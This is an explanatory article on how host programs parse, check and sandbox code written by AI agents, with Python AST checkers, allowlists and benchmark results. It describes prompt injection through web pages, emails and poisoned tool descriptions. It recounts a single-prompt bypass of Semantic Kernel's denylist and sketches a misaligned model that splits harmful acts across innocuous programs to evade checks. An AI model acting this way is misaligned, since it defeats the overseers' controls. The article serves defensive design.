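# Parsing and executing model-generated code safely in tool-use systems

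## What happens between a model's text and a running program

A large language model only produces text. For it to look up a flight or change a calendar entry, another program, called the host program, has to read the text, work out what the model has requested, and do it. The functions that the host program lets the model call are called tools. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and calling more tools.

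The request can take two forms. In a structured tool call, the model names one tool and gives its arguments as data, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values and lists. In a code action, the model writes program code in which the tools appear as ordinary functions. The difference matters for safety because the host program can check a structured call, which has a known format, against a list of tools and their permitted arguments, while a code action can do anything its environment allows, including things that no tool offers.

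Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Oslo to Lisbon on a certain day, and the host program has one tool that searches for flights and another that buys a ticket. The model could write this code action:

```python
flights = search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-14")
cheapest = min(flights, key=lambda f: f["price"])
book_flight(cheapest["id"])
```

The first line stores a list of flights. The second picks the cheapest one with `min`, which compares flights by price using a `lambda`, a small function without a name. The third buys the ticket.

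With structured tool calls the same job starts with a message like this:

```json
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"origin": "OSL", "destination": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-14"}}
```

The host program runs the search and adds the whole list of flights to the model's input. The model reads the list, picks a flight, and writes a second message with the name `book_flight` and the flight's id. The model now compares the prices itself, which requires an extra pass through the model and enough tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to hold the list.

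*Code Mode*, a 2025 Cloudflare blog post by Varda and Pai, describes how a tool call is processed. The model emits a special token that corresponds to no text and marks the start of the call, then the call itself in JSON, then an end token. The software running the model pauses it, parses the JSON and passes the call to the agent program, which invokes the tool. The result comes back between other special tokens. Users cannot type these tokens, so the model can tell a tool result from the user's words. The tokens show where text came from, but they do not stop the model from following instructions inside it.

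### Why developers let models write code

One argument for having models write code instead of tool calls is that they are trained on more realistic examples of code. Varda and Pai point out that the training data includes code from millions of open-source projects, whereas most of the tool calls in it are contrived examples that the models' developers made for training. The other argument is that code can do more per request.

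*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python. Earlier researchers had used models to write code for robots and game characters, but typically with a fixed set of hand-made commands and little room to react to events. In CodeAct, an interpreter runs the code and returns the output or error message to the model, which can repair its program or write the next one. Python already has if-statements, whereas with JSON somebody would have to build a special tool to imitate one. Python also has variables and for-loops, so a single action can pass one tool's result to another or repeat a sequence of calls for every item in a list.

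Two experiments tested the two arguments separately. In the first, 17 models had to make just one tool call per task, so loops and variables gave no advantage. Most models still did about as well with code as with JSON or plain text, or better. The second used 82 harder tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with code and more than 7 with the other formats. Code was the best format for 12 of the 17 models, though no open-weight model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

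Those models are now outdated, and the results of newer comparisons are more mixed. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark, and code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. Code's advantage was clearest with large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when it had to issue about 70 at once in JSON, but dropped none at 100 when it wrote a script. However, the tools in this test only echoed their arguments back, and in the chained tasks the models filled in intermediate values from their own knowledge. The results therefore show how well models write correct calls, but provide little evidence of how well their programs handle real data.

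Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, came closer to that with a simulated office with 42 tools, where a checker inspected the state of the office after each task. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) Letting three open-weight models write scripts cut their token use by 70 to 90%. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, while the third model's gain was too small to rule out chance.

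Much of the saving comes from fewer round trips. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for its version of the technique, gives the example of checking the expenses of 20 employees. Separate calls need 20 passes through the model and pull thousands of expense lines into its input. A script does all the lookups in a loop and returns only the people who overspent. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer input tokens at the same accuracy. On customer-service tasks where each turn needs only one or two calls, scores stayed the same but the cost rose by about 8%.

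Code does not work better than structured calls for every model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple with 511 tools, supports both modes in the same environment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a large Qwen model did 7 to 8 percentage points better with code, the mode made little difference for GPT-5.4, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. Structured calls are easier to parse and audit, and the mode tolerates malformed output, but it is clumsy for tasks with complicated control flow.

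In practice, the two forms nest. Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, which the company still labelled experimental in June 2026, gives the model a single tool that runs code, so the host program receives a structured tool call whose argument is a program. Apple's structured mode has a similar tool. When Cloudflare's generated program calls, say, a flight search, the call leaves the isolated environment where the code runs and returns to the host side. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, software there intercepts the call before the real tool acts. A host program built this way can refuse the code when it arrives, and can also refuse each tool call the code makes. Each call consists of a plain name and a set of arguments, and is easier to check than the code because the arguments are by then actual values rather than expressions.

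The travel program combines tasks that vendors treat differently. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide to the company's JavaScript equivalent, recommends scripts for filtering and combining results, and direct calls by default for writes and for anything that needs approval. By that advice, code should handle the search and price comparison, and the purchase should be a separate structured call. Cloudflare's software can instead pause a program when it reaches a tool that requires approval, and continue once a person agrees. In both designs, a person approves the chosen flight before it is paid for, but the three lines above, run as written, would buy it without that approval.

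### From text to effects in Python

A code action is at first just a string. The Python interpreter processes it in several stages, and a host program can stop after any of them.

First the tokenizer cuts the text into names, numbers, strings, operators and line endings. Programmers call these pieces tokens too, though they have nothing to do with a model's tokens. The first line of the travel program begins with the name `flights`, the operator `=`, the name `search_flights` and an opening parenthesis. Then the parser arranges the pieces into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of statements and expressions. Much simplified, the tree for the travel program looks like this:

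```text
Module
  Assign  flights   <-  Call search_flights(...)
  Assign  cheapest  <-  Call min(flights, key=Lambda)
  Expr                  Call book_flight(...)
```

A host program can use the syntax tree to list every function that the code calls by name, without running any of it. The tree doesn't show which function each name will refer to when the code runs. For example, if the tree contains the name `book_flight`, something outside the tree determines whether calling it runs a test version or reaches a live payment system.

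Next, Python compiles the tree into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions such as "load this name", "call it" and "store the result". The `lambda` gets a small block of bytecode to itself. Last comes execution, which needs a namespace, the table of names and values that the code can see and change while it runs. In the language reference for Python, a string passed to the built-in functions `exec` or `eval` counts as a code block, just as a script does, and Python executes each block in a frame, a record that determines where execution continues when the block ends. Written out, the stages look like this:

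```python
tree = ast.parse(source)                  # text, tokens, AST
code = compile(tree, "action", "exec")    # bytecode
namespace = {"search_flights": search_flights,
             "book_flight": book_flight}
exec(code, namespace)                     # execution
```

The program itself can't have any effects until the last line. The earlier lines only turn text into data, so parsing code that would delete every file on a disk doesn't delete anything. Parsing does use memory and time, and very large or deeply nested source can crash the interpreter, so this stage also needs a size limit. Keeping the stages separate lets the host program check the code before running it. If the host passes the raw string straight to `exec`, all the stages run in one call, with no chance for a check between them. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes this shortcut, with `eval`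 running on the server, as the simplest agent design and a significant security risk. `eval` accepts only a single expression, so a program with assignments, like the travel program, needs `exec`.

When the program runs, each line takes effect in turn. The first line sends a query to a search service. The second uses only the program's memory. Python creates the `lambda` function, and `min` calls it once for each flight. The third line makes a purchase, which is a state mutation, a change to stored data that remains after the operation ends.

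Python parses the whole program before running any of it, so a syntax error anywhere stops the program before line one and only requires a retry. A call to a function that does not exist is worse, because Python looks up names only when it reaches them. If the model had added a fourth line that called an invented `send_receipt`, the error would appear after the purchase. An agent that corrected that line and reran the whole program would buy a second ticket.

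### Three sources of harm

The most common problem is accidental error. In tests by Patel and colleagues, the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini dropped by 20 to 27 percentage points when they switched from JSON to code. The models wrote the two characters `\n` where a real line break belonged, so Python rejected their multi-line scripts as invalid syntax. The paper treats this as a weakness of older models, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5, whose score did not drop, so age can't be the whole explanation.

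Other mistakes get past the parser. When Rai removed short hand-written notes on what each tool returns, the weakest model's success rate fell from 56% to 16% and another's from 89% to 66%. Both rates were lower than the same models had achieved with ordinary structured calls. A wrong guess about what a tool returns can also go unnoticed. In the travel program, if `search_flights` returns prices as text, `min` compares them character by character, "1180" sorts before "240", and the agent buys the expensive ticket without any error message. Ma and colleagues found agents stuck in loops, and among the failures of four strong models, 8 to 13% were due solely to unintended extra actions, such as surplus entries or leftovers from earlier attempts.

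Fairly ordinary precautions help a lot against mistakes in generated code, because mistakes, unlike attacks, aren't designed to get past them. These precautions include a time limit to stop endless loops, a check that every function exists and that its arguments have the right type, clear error messages, and a way to undo changes. Even a denylist, which lists what the host program refuses and permits everything else, will catch some careless code.

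Prompt injection is a deliberate attack. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act for the attacker and against its user. Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions. Rai found that a poisoned description could completely steer a model that chose which tools the agent would see.

Code actions change how untrusted data can affect the system. In the travel program, an instruction hidden in a flight listing cannot rewrite line three, because the model finished writing the program before the search ran. With structured calls, the model would have read the listing before writing the next call. But an attacker who controls a listing can still enter a price of one euro, and `min` will select it without the model being misled. And if the program prints the listings, any hidden instruction in them will be in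 the model's input when it writes the next program.

A safeguard that stops most bad programs may still fail against an attacker, who can keep trying until one gets through. NVIDIA gives the example of a text filter that blocks Python's `os` module but not `subprocess`, which can also start other programs. A sounder approach combines an allowlist, where the host program refuses anything not explicitly permitted, with a sandbox, an environment that limits from outside what running code can reach. Neither stops a permitted tool from buying the wrong ticket using attacker-supplied data, so the host program also needs to track where a call's arguments came from.

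The third source is a model that itself pursues a goal its developers and users do not want. NVIDIA's post covers only errors and prompt injection, and none of the benchmarks above tested for this one. It is the hardest case to design for because the author of the code is the adversary. Such a model may know how the checks work. It can spread a harmful act over several programs that each look harmless, or make valid calls to permitted tools for a bad purpose. Asking the model to explain its code is useful for finding mistakes but provides little assurance here. The remaining defenses are limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation: few tools with narrow powers, logs that the generated code cannot alter, human approval for high-stakes actions, and credentials that the code cannot access, as in Cloudflare's design.

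A host program usually can't tell which of the three cases it is facing, because a `book_flight` call with the wrong id looks the same in each. Developers have to decide beforehand how bad a case to plan for, based on what the agent reads and what it can change. Protection against mistakes may well be enough for an agent that only reads public timetables. An agent that reads strangers' messages and has access to a payment card needs protection against injection from the start. Ignoring the third case becomes harder to justify as models become more capable and their tools more powerful.

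The host program first finds the code in the model's reply, parses it, and checks the syntax tree. It then either turns the code into something callable or passes the tree to a restricted interpreter, which executes it one operation at a time and supports only permitted operations. Before each tool call, the interpreter can trace where the arguments came from. While the code runs, the host program has to protect its own variables and modules, and limit or reverse the changes that tools make elsewhere. Isolating the process in which the code runs adds an outer layer of protection.

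## Extracting and parsing the code

A chat model usually mixes code with explanation, so the host program first has to identify which part of the reply to run. Developers can have the model mark the code within its text or send it separately.

Models usually mark code within text with a fenced block in Markdown, a formatting convention that most chat models follow. The model writes a line with three backticks and often the word `python`, then the code, then three more backticks. Tags work the same way. In tests for *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark of risky code, the CodeAct agent was prompted to put code in an `execute` tag, and to execute code for the user where possible instead of just providing it. The distinction between code to run and code to show matters because models also use code blocks for text that nobody should run, such as sample output or a faulty program they are criticizing.

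Alternatively, the model can put the code in a dedicated argument of a structured tool call, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, and put any explanation elsewhere in the reply. The host program then gets the code by decoding the JSON and doesn't have to search the reply for it.

A dedicated field is also safer. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email in which an attacker has put a fenced block of Python. If the model quotes the block in its summary, a host program that runs every fenced block will run the attacker's code. With a dedicated field, the code runs only if the model copies it into a tool call, which would take a successful prompt injection or a bad mistake.

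The field does add a layer of encoding. JSON doesn't allow a raw line break inside a string, so the model writes `\n` and the decoder turns it into a line break. If the model writes `\\n` instead, decoding leaves the two characters `\n` in the script, and Python rejects it. Stray `\n` pairs caused the large losses that Patel and colleagues measured for three GPT models. Their setup had another layer because the script sat inside a shell command, which was itself the argument of a tool call. A host program can't safely replace every such pair with a line break, because correct programs also contain the pair inside strings, for example in a two-line message, and the replacement would break them.

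### When the boundaries are unclear

The most common ambiguity is a reply that contains several code blocks, and every simple rule for handling them fails in some cases. If the model writes a program to book a ticket and then a corrected version in the same reply, a host program that runs every block buys two tickets. Running only the first block executes the uncorrected version. Running only the last block fails when the model splits one program into two blocks and puts the definitions in the first.

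The prompt can require exactly one block, as another of the prompts in *RedCode* does. If the host program finds more, it is better to run none of them and send back a short message asking for a single program. This takes one more pass through the model, but a wrong guess about which block to run may buy a plane ticket the user doesn't want. If there is no block, the host program should treat the reply as an ordinary answer. Parsing the whole reply as Python is not a reliable test for code, because some ordinary replies are valid Python. For example, "Yes, done" parses as a pair of variable names.

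Replies can also stop early because they reach the model's limit on output length. A missing closing fence is one sign of this, and model providers' APIs generally report why the output ended. The host program should refuse to run a truncated program even if it parses. For example, if a program cancels a booking on line one and makes a new one on line two, the first line alone is valid Python, but running it leaves the traveler without a flight. Repairing truncated JSON by adding the missing brackets carries the same risk, because an order quantity of 1500 could be cut off to 15.

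A program that creates a Markdown file may itself contain three backticks, and a naive search for the closing fence will cut the program off there. Whatever rule the host program uses to find the end of the code, it should extract the code once and pass the same string to every later stage. If the checker and the executor extract the code separately, they may end it at different places, and the executor will then run code that differs from what was checked.

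### Parsing modes and their limits

Python's standard tool for parsing code is `ast.parse`. In its default mode, `"exec"`, it accepts any number of statements and returns a `Module` node that holds them in a list. In `"eval"` mode, it accepts only one expression, which is code that has a value, such as `2 + 3` or a function call. A third mode, `"single"`, is for input typed at an interactive prompt. When a host program expects one function call, `"eval"` mode is a simple first filter, though the expression can still call any function.

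`ast.literal_eval` turns text into a value only if the text consists entirely of literals, which are values written out directly, such as strings, numbers, `True`, `None`, and lists, dictionaries and similar containers of these. It doesn't look up names or call functions, so it can read `{"seats": 2}` but raises an error on `{"seats": n}`. It also rejects JSON's lowercase `true`, which Python parses as a variable name, so a JSON parser is the right tool for JSON.

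The documentation for Python's *ast* module used to call `literal_eval` safe, but now says that this was misleading and recommends against using the function on untrusted data. It can't run code, but a fairly small input can exhaust memory or crash the process, and some inputs take excessive processor time. An error handler in the same process can't catch such a crash in `literal_eval` or `ast.parse`, because it dies with the process. If an attacker may have influenced the text, limiting its size is therefore not enough, and the host program should parse it in a separate process with memory and time limits.

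A successful parse proves only that the text is grammatical, not that Python can compile it. For example, `return 42` parses but doesn't compile, because a return statement has to be inside a function. The parser also doesn't check whether names exist, arguments have the right types, loops end, the program does what the user asked, or running it would delete the user's files.

The parse result also depends on the Python version. Version 3.14 added template strings, which earlier parsers reject. `ast.parse` can imitate an older grammar, but Python's documentation describes this as a best effort, with no guarantee that the result matches the older version's. The simplest way to avoid mismatches is to check and run the code with the same version.

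### Returning the value of the last line

Python's interactive prompt displays the value of an expression without a `print`. Training data contains a lot of code in this style, and models often end a program with a bare expression as its output, but a plain `exec` discards the value.

The syntax tree offers a way to keep it. *PolyDebug* (2025), which presents a debugger for programs that mix languages, describes the method for Python: split the last statement from the rest, run the rest with `exec`, then pass the last statement to `eval` to get its value. A careful version looks like this:

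```python
tree = ast.parse(source)
last = None
if tree.body and isinstance(tree.body[-1], ast.Expr):
    last = ast.Expression(tree.body.pop().value)

body = compile(tree, "action", "exec")
final = compile(last, "action", "eval") if last else None

exec(body, namespace)
value = eval(final, namespace) if final else None
```

The code checks for `ast.Expr` because the last statement may be an assignment or a loop, which has no value to return. It calls `compile` on both parts before running either, so that a compile error in the last statement is raised before the earlier ones take effect. The travel program ends with a bare call to `book_flight`, so this code would return the booking confirmation. The code runs the program with no restrictions, so it needs the checks and isolation that later sections describe.

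*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, uses a simpler method. Its tool tries to compile the whole text as one expression and, if that works, returns the value. Otherwise it runs the text as statements and returns whatever they printed. This method returns nothing for a program that sets `x = 5` on one line and ends with `x * 2` on the next, whereas splitting the syntax tree returns 10. However, the tool keeps its variables between calls, so the model can still get the value by sending `x * 2` by itself afterwards.

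The tool compiles the text to decide whether to run it with `eval` or `exec`, and compiling has no side effects. Trying `eval` first and falling back to `exec` after any error could run the same code twice. If `book_flight` bought a ticket and then failed while formatting the receipt, `exec` would buy a second ticket.

### Running one call without eval

If the model only needs to make one call with fixed arguments, the host program can read the call from the syntax tree and never execute the model's code. Suppose the booking tool takes a flight id and a number of seats, and the model writes:

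```python
book_flight(flight_id="TP481", seats=2)
```

Parsed in `"eval"` mode, this becomes:

```text
Expression(
    body=Call(
        func=Name(id='book_flight', ctx=Load()),
        keywords=[
            keyword(
                arg='flight_id',
                value=Constant(value='TP481')),
            keyword(
                arg='seats',
                value=Constant(value=2))]))
```

The `Call` node has a field for the function and one for the named arguments. (`Load` just means that the code reads the name and doesn't assign to it.) Arguments without names would appear in another field, `args`. Everything the host program needs is already there as data:

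```python
def read_call(text):
    if len(text) > 2000:
        raise ValueError("the call is too long")
    call = ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body
    if not (isinstance(call, ast.Call)
            and isinstance(call.func, ast.Name)):
        raise ValueError("write a single call to a tool")
    if call.args:
        raise ValueError("give every argument by name")
    arguments = {}
    for item in call.keywords:
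        if item.arg is None or item.arg in arguments:
            raise ValueError("unpacked or repeated argument")
        arguments[item.arg] = ast.literal_eval(item.value)
    return call.func.id, arguments
```

For the example, the function returns the name `"book_flight"` and the dictionary `{"flight_id": "TP481", "seats": 2}`. `literal_eval` accepts a node as well as a string, and it rejects any argument that isn't a literal. If the model writes `flight_id=cheapest["id"]`, or puts another function call where the id should be, the host program gets an error and nothing runs. With `eval`, Python would have run that inner call before `book_flight` started.

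The check for repeated arguments is necessary because current versions of Python catch repeats only when they compile code, and this code is never compiled. Without the check, `seats=2, seats=9` would become nine seats without raising an error. If an approval screen showed the user the first value, the user would agree to two seats and pay for nine.

Next the host program compares the call with the tool's schema, the description of which arguments the tool takes and what values they can have, and looks up the function in a table:

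```python
TOOLS = {
    "book_flight": (book_flight, {
        "flight_id": lambda v: type(v) is str and 3 <= len(v) <= 7,
        "seats": lambda v: type(v) is int and 1 <= v <= 9}),
}

def dispatch(name, arguments):
    if name not in TOOLS:
        raise ValueError(f"there is no tool named {name}")
    function, checks = TOOLS[name]
    if arguments.keys() != checks.keys():
        raise ValueError(f"{name} takes: {', '.join(checks)}")
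    for key, is_valid in checks.items():
        if not is_valid(arguments[key]):
            raise ValueError(f"invalid value for {key}")
    return function(**arguments)
```

The table is an allowlist. If the program instead looked the name up among all the functions in the host program, the model could call any of them, including ones not meant as tools. The check on `seats` tests the exact type because Python counts `True` as an integer, and `seats=True` would otherwise book one seat. A range check is also necessary because `-2` is an integer. Srivastava and colleagues validate calls similarly, checking that required arguments are present, types match, and values satisfy any declared limits.

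This makes code as safe and as limited as a structured tool call. The host program can't run the travel program this way, because the third line uses a value that the second line computes. It also can't check whether TP481 is the flight the user wanted.

### Sending errors back to the model

When parsing fails, Python raises a `SyntaxError` with a message, a line number and a position in the line. The host program can pass these to the model with the offending line and ask for a corrected version. *CodeV* (2025), a system that lets a model analyze images by writing code, returns error messages from its Python sandbox to the model, which can then rewrite the code or continue without the tool. Schema errors can be handled the same way, and a specific message such as "The value of seats must be a whole number from 1 to 9" is more useful than "invalid call" because it identifies what to change.

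The error message should also state whether any code ran. If parsing or schema validation failed, nothing ran, so the model can safely resend the whole program. If the program failed partway through, as with the invented `send_receipt`, rerunning all of it could repeat the purchase. The host program must also limit the number of attempts, because a model that repeats the same mistake can keep the loop going indefinitely.

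Because agents can repair failed code, some of the evidence on code actions should be read differently. Patel and colleagues ended each task after one script and gave no credit for a script that failed to run, so that code and JSON would use the same number of model calls. That was a fair way to compare the formats, but the models that wrote stray `\n` characters never saw the error message. In one test, on chains of dependent calls, GPT-4.1 scored 98% with JSON and 40% with code. Returning the error to the model might have recovered much of that loss, but it would have required more model calls.

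### Scoring calls by their trees

Researchers also use syntax trees to measure how well models write calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark for this, from which Patel and colleagues drew their tasks. The benchmark's AST method doesn't run the functions, so it can cover thousands of them without connecting to working services.

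Each task has a reference answer that lists the acceptable values for every argument. For the booking above, it might allow only "TP481" and 2, while a search task might accept either "Lisbon" or "LIS". The checker parses the model's call, compares the function name, looks for missing arguments, and tests whether each value has the right type and appears in its list. Under the rules that *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework, restates for a language model judge, the number of calls must match exactly when a task needs several. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* page notes that some requests can't be met with any of the available functions, and in those cases the model should make no call.

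The comparison can reject correct calls. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, found several causes:

- A list of search keywords fails if the model gives them in a different order from the reference.
- A call fails if it omits an argument whose documented default is exactly the expected value.
- "15 June" doesn't match "15th June".
- An argument that is itself a set of labelled values makes the checker stop with an error, even when the answer is identical to the reference.
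- The checker misreads a list of lists as a list of alternative answers.

On BFCL's own single-turn tasks, the choice of checker makes little difference. The original checker accepted 84% of GPT-5.3-chat's answers, and a more flexible one written by Agarwal and colleagues accepted 87%. But across five datasets with about 156,000 answers, the original accepted 35% and the flexible one 86%. Anyone who uses the BFCL checker for their own tools should read a sample of its rejections before trusting the score. The flexible checker probably accepts some wrong answers. It ignores the order of simple lists, so it would accept the stops of a journey in the wrong order, and it accepts some phrases that are only similar to the reference.

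Agarwal and colleagues tried using a language model as the judge and found that it often approved calls with subtly wrong values. Those are the errors that matter most when a call has real effects. In one of their examples, an extra zero turns an order for 150 shares into one for 1,500.

A match means that the model wrote the call the benchmark's creators expected. It doesn't show whether the tool works, what it returns, whether the model can use the result, or whether the agent had permission to make the call. The expected call can also be wrong. In a different dataset, which has 506 conversational tasks, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 reference answers, including one that passed a checking account number when the user had asked about savings. BFCL also has tasks where the evaluator runs the call. In an example from UK Government BEIS's *BFCL* documentation, the call computes a binomial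 probability, and the result has to match exactly.

Recent scores vary with the subset of tasks and the scoring rules. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models with JSON calls, and they scored between 67% and 86%. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.4 both solved 96% of 100 single-turn tasks. On 139 tasks taken from real users' requests, GPT-5.3-chat solved 79% and GPT-5.4 solved 78%. On 150 multi-turn tasks, where the calls run in a simulated environment and the evaluator checks the resulting state, GPT-5.3-chat solved 62% and GPT-5.4 solved 77%. Neither team's results are comparable with the official leaderboard, because both teams used their own scorers and samples. Even scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's own evaluation software may differ from the official ones when it runs on only part of the benchmark, according to its documentation.

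## Checking the syntax tree before execution

The host program has to run the travel program as code, but it can examine the whole program first. In Python, the usual way is to visit every node of the syntax tree and check it against a policy.

Most policies have rules about node types, imports, calls and attributes. The node type shows which language feature the code uses; for example, a `while` loop is a `While` node and a `lambda` is a `Lambda` node. `Import` and `ImportFrom` nodes hold module names, and a `Call` node holds the function being called. An `Attribute` node holds the name after a dot, such as `save` in `image.save`. The agent in *CaveAgent* (2026), which keeps Python objects in memory between turns, has separate rules for imports, functions and attributes.

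A small checker for the travel agent might look like this:

```python
NODES = {ast.Module, ast.Import, ast.alias, ast.Assign, ast.Expr,
         ast.For, ast.If, ast.Compare, ast.Lt, ast.Call, ast.keyword,
         ast.Attribute, ast.Subscript, ast.Name, ast.Constant,
         ast.Load, ast.Store}
MODULES = {"math"}
FUNCTIONS = {"search_flights", "book_flight", "min", "print"}
ATTRIBUTES = {"ceil", "floor"}

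def is_permitted(node, called):
    if type(node) not in NODES:
        return False
    if isinstance(node, ast.alias):        # an imported module
        return node.name in MODULES and node.asname is None
    if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
        return (node.attr in ATTRIBUTES
                and isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Load))
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        return isinstance(node.func, (ast.Name, ast.Attribute))
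    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        return (not node.id.startswith("_")
                and (node.id in FUNCTIONS) == (id(node) in called))
    return True

def check(tree):
    nodes = list(ast.walk(tree))
    called = {id(n.func) for n in nodes if isinstance(n, ast.Call)}
    for node in nodes:
        if not is_permitted(node, called):
            line = getattr(node, "lineno", "unknown")
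            kind = type(node).__name__
            raise ValueError(f"line {line}: {kind} not permitted here")
```

`ast.walk` goes through the whole tree, including the code inside loops and arguments. The code may use the name of a function on the list only to call it, and may not call any other name. If the checker looked only at `Call` nodes, it would accept `min(ids, key=book_flight)` as a harmless call to `min`, even though `min` would call `book_flight` on each id. It would also accept a program that assigns another function to the name `min` and then calls it.

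A name that the code doesn't call may be an ordinary variable, so the checker usually lets it through. The namespace must therefore contain no functions except the listed ones. `exec` adds all of Python's built-in functions to a namespace unless the host program supplies its own table under the name `__builtins__`. Import statements work only if that table contains `__import__`. The checker refuses names that begin with an underscore so that the code can't pass `__import__` to another function.

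The host program should compile the same tree it checked. If it parses the text again, the new tree could differ from the one it checked.

### Allowlists and denylists

The checker above uses allowlists throughout. The author of a denylist has to think of everything dangerous in advance.

*MoMHa* (2026) presents a system in which a model writes harnesses, the programs that manage another model's inputs and outputs. Its checker has a denylist of modules such as `os` and `socket`, calls such as `eval`, `open` and `getattr`, and attributes such as `system` and `popen`. The list grows or shrinks with the risk level of the task. A rule against the attribute `system` also blocks harmless code that uses the same name for something else. Code that passes the check still runs in a sandbox with almost no environment variables and limits of 30 seconds per call and five minutes overall.

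A denylist can also treat some calls as more dangerous than others. The checker in *R/utils_ast.R*, a file in a package for the statistical language R, blocks calls that start other programs or evaluate new code. It requires the user's permission for calls that delete or download files, and blocks those too if the host program has no way to ask. It also stops generated code from overwriting variables the package has marked as protected, and returns an error message with an instruction for the model to save the result under a new name.

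Microsoft (2026) described how a denylist failed in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An agent could search stored records, such as hotels in a city. The framework inserted the city name the model supplied into the text of a Python `lambda` and ran the result with `eval`. The developers had foreseen that the "city" might contain code. Their checker required the outermost node to be a lambda and searched the tree for forbidden names. They also ran `eval` without Python's built-in functions.

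Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to get past these defenses and start a program on the agent's host machine. The denylist omitted several names that the attack needed, and the check on the outermost node did not restrict what the lambda contained. Removing the built-in functions did not stop the attack because the code reached powerful functions through ordinary Python values.

The repaired version has an allowlist of node types, such as comparisons, arithmetic and literals, and an allowlist of functions. The only bare name it accepts is the lambda's own parameter. It keeps a denylist of attributes as one of four layers. Not generating code for this task would be simpler. If the framework kept the city in a variable and compared each record with it, a strange city name would match no hotels.

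Allowlists also handle changes to the language better. According to its *API overview*, RestrictedPython, a library that compiles a limited subset of Python, refuses any node type for which its developers haven't written a rule, so new syntax stays blocked until somebody has considered it. The library's list of *Changes from Python 3.13 to Python 3.14* shows two new node types, both for template strings. Template strings may well be harmless, but a denylist written for version 3.13 wouldn't include them, so after an upgrade it would let them through before anyone had checked.

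### Two recent designs

DrugClaw is an agent that answers questions about medicines from sources such as official drug labels. For each lookup, a model writes a short Python program. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that combines a denylist with allowlists. The denylist bans nine node types, covering `while` loops, `with` blocks, classes, lambdas, asynchronous code, and the `global` and `nonlocal` statements. The allowlists let a program import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and use only about two dozen built-in functions, including `min`, `sorted`, `len` and `print`.

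The program accesses a database through a proxy, an object that stands in for the real database object and passes on permitted requests. The proxy blocks special attributes such as `__class__`, which could lead from the database object into the host program. A time limit stops programs that run too long. If the checker rejects a program, or the program breaks a rule or runs out of time, DrugClaw calls the database's standard search function with the original question. It logs the failure but doesn't show it to the user. This fallback is safe because a lookup changes nothing, but an agent that books travel has no equally safe default for a purchase.

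The checker rejected fewer than 1% of the generated programs, and fewer than 0.5% of database calls reached the time limit. The rules therefore rarely interfere with this agent, whose programs are mostly short lookups written by GPT-5-mini. These figures provide no evidence about attacks, because a checker that accepted every program would also have a low rejection rate. Testing its resistance to attack would require writing programs designed to defeat it, counting how many pass, and trying again after each repair.

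*SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST that answers questions about images and video, such as whether a car is moving toward the camera. The model writes one piece of Python at a time, and variables remain in memory for the next piece. A syntax tree check rejects file and network access, `exec` and `eval`, and direct imports of libraries that use the graphics processor. A second check searches the text for patterns such as `.save` and `.to_csv`, because many Python objects have methods that write files without a visible call to `open`.

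A text search is easy to add, but it can't tell code from other text. A search for the word `open` flags this harmless line:

```python
print("The gate will open at nine")
```

In the syntax tree, the sentence is a `Constant` and the line calls only `print`. Text searches can also miss code with unusual spacing or line breaks, which make no difference to the parser. A rule for attribute names would catch file-writing methods more precisely than a text search, because `.save` appears in the tree as an `Attribute` node. Both kinds of check depend on a list of methods, and Python libraries have many methods that write files.

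When SpatialClaw rejects code, it returns the reason to the model, which can revise the code and try again. The system limits the number of consecutive failures. Its rules help against careless code, but a determined attacker would probably find a file-writing method that neither list contains.

### The cost of strict rules

DrugClaw's policy would reject the travel program because of the `lambda` in its second line. The small checker at the start of this section would reject it too. Nothing about that lambda is dangerous, as it only reads a flight's price. This version does the same job without it:

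```python
flights = search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-14")
cheapest = flights[0]
for flight in flights:
    if flight["price"] < cheapest["price"]:
        cheapest = flight
book_flight(cheapest["id"])
```

The new program satisfies both policies, as long as the two travel tools are in the namespace. If two flights have the same price, it picks the first one, as `min` did. If the search finds no flights, both versions stop with an error before buying anything.

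There is a shorter way to satisfy DrugClaw's rules, which forbid lambdas but not ordinary function definitions:

```python
def price(flight):
    return flight["price"]

flights = search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-14")
cheapest = min(flights, key=price)
book_flight(cheapest["id"])
```

The ban on lambdas is hard to justify. Wang and colleagues explain it as a way to exclude tricks with function definitions that complicate static analysis. But a named function can do everything a lambda can, and it can also have decorators, which run as soon as Python creates the function. A policy that forbids lambdas for this reason should also forbid `def`, or examine both.

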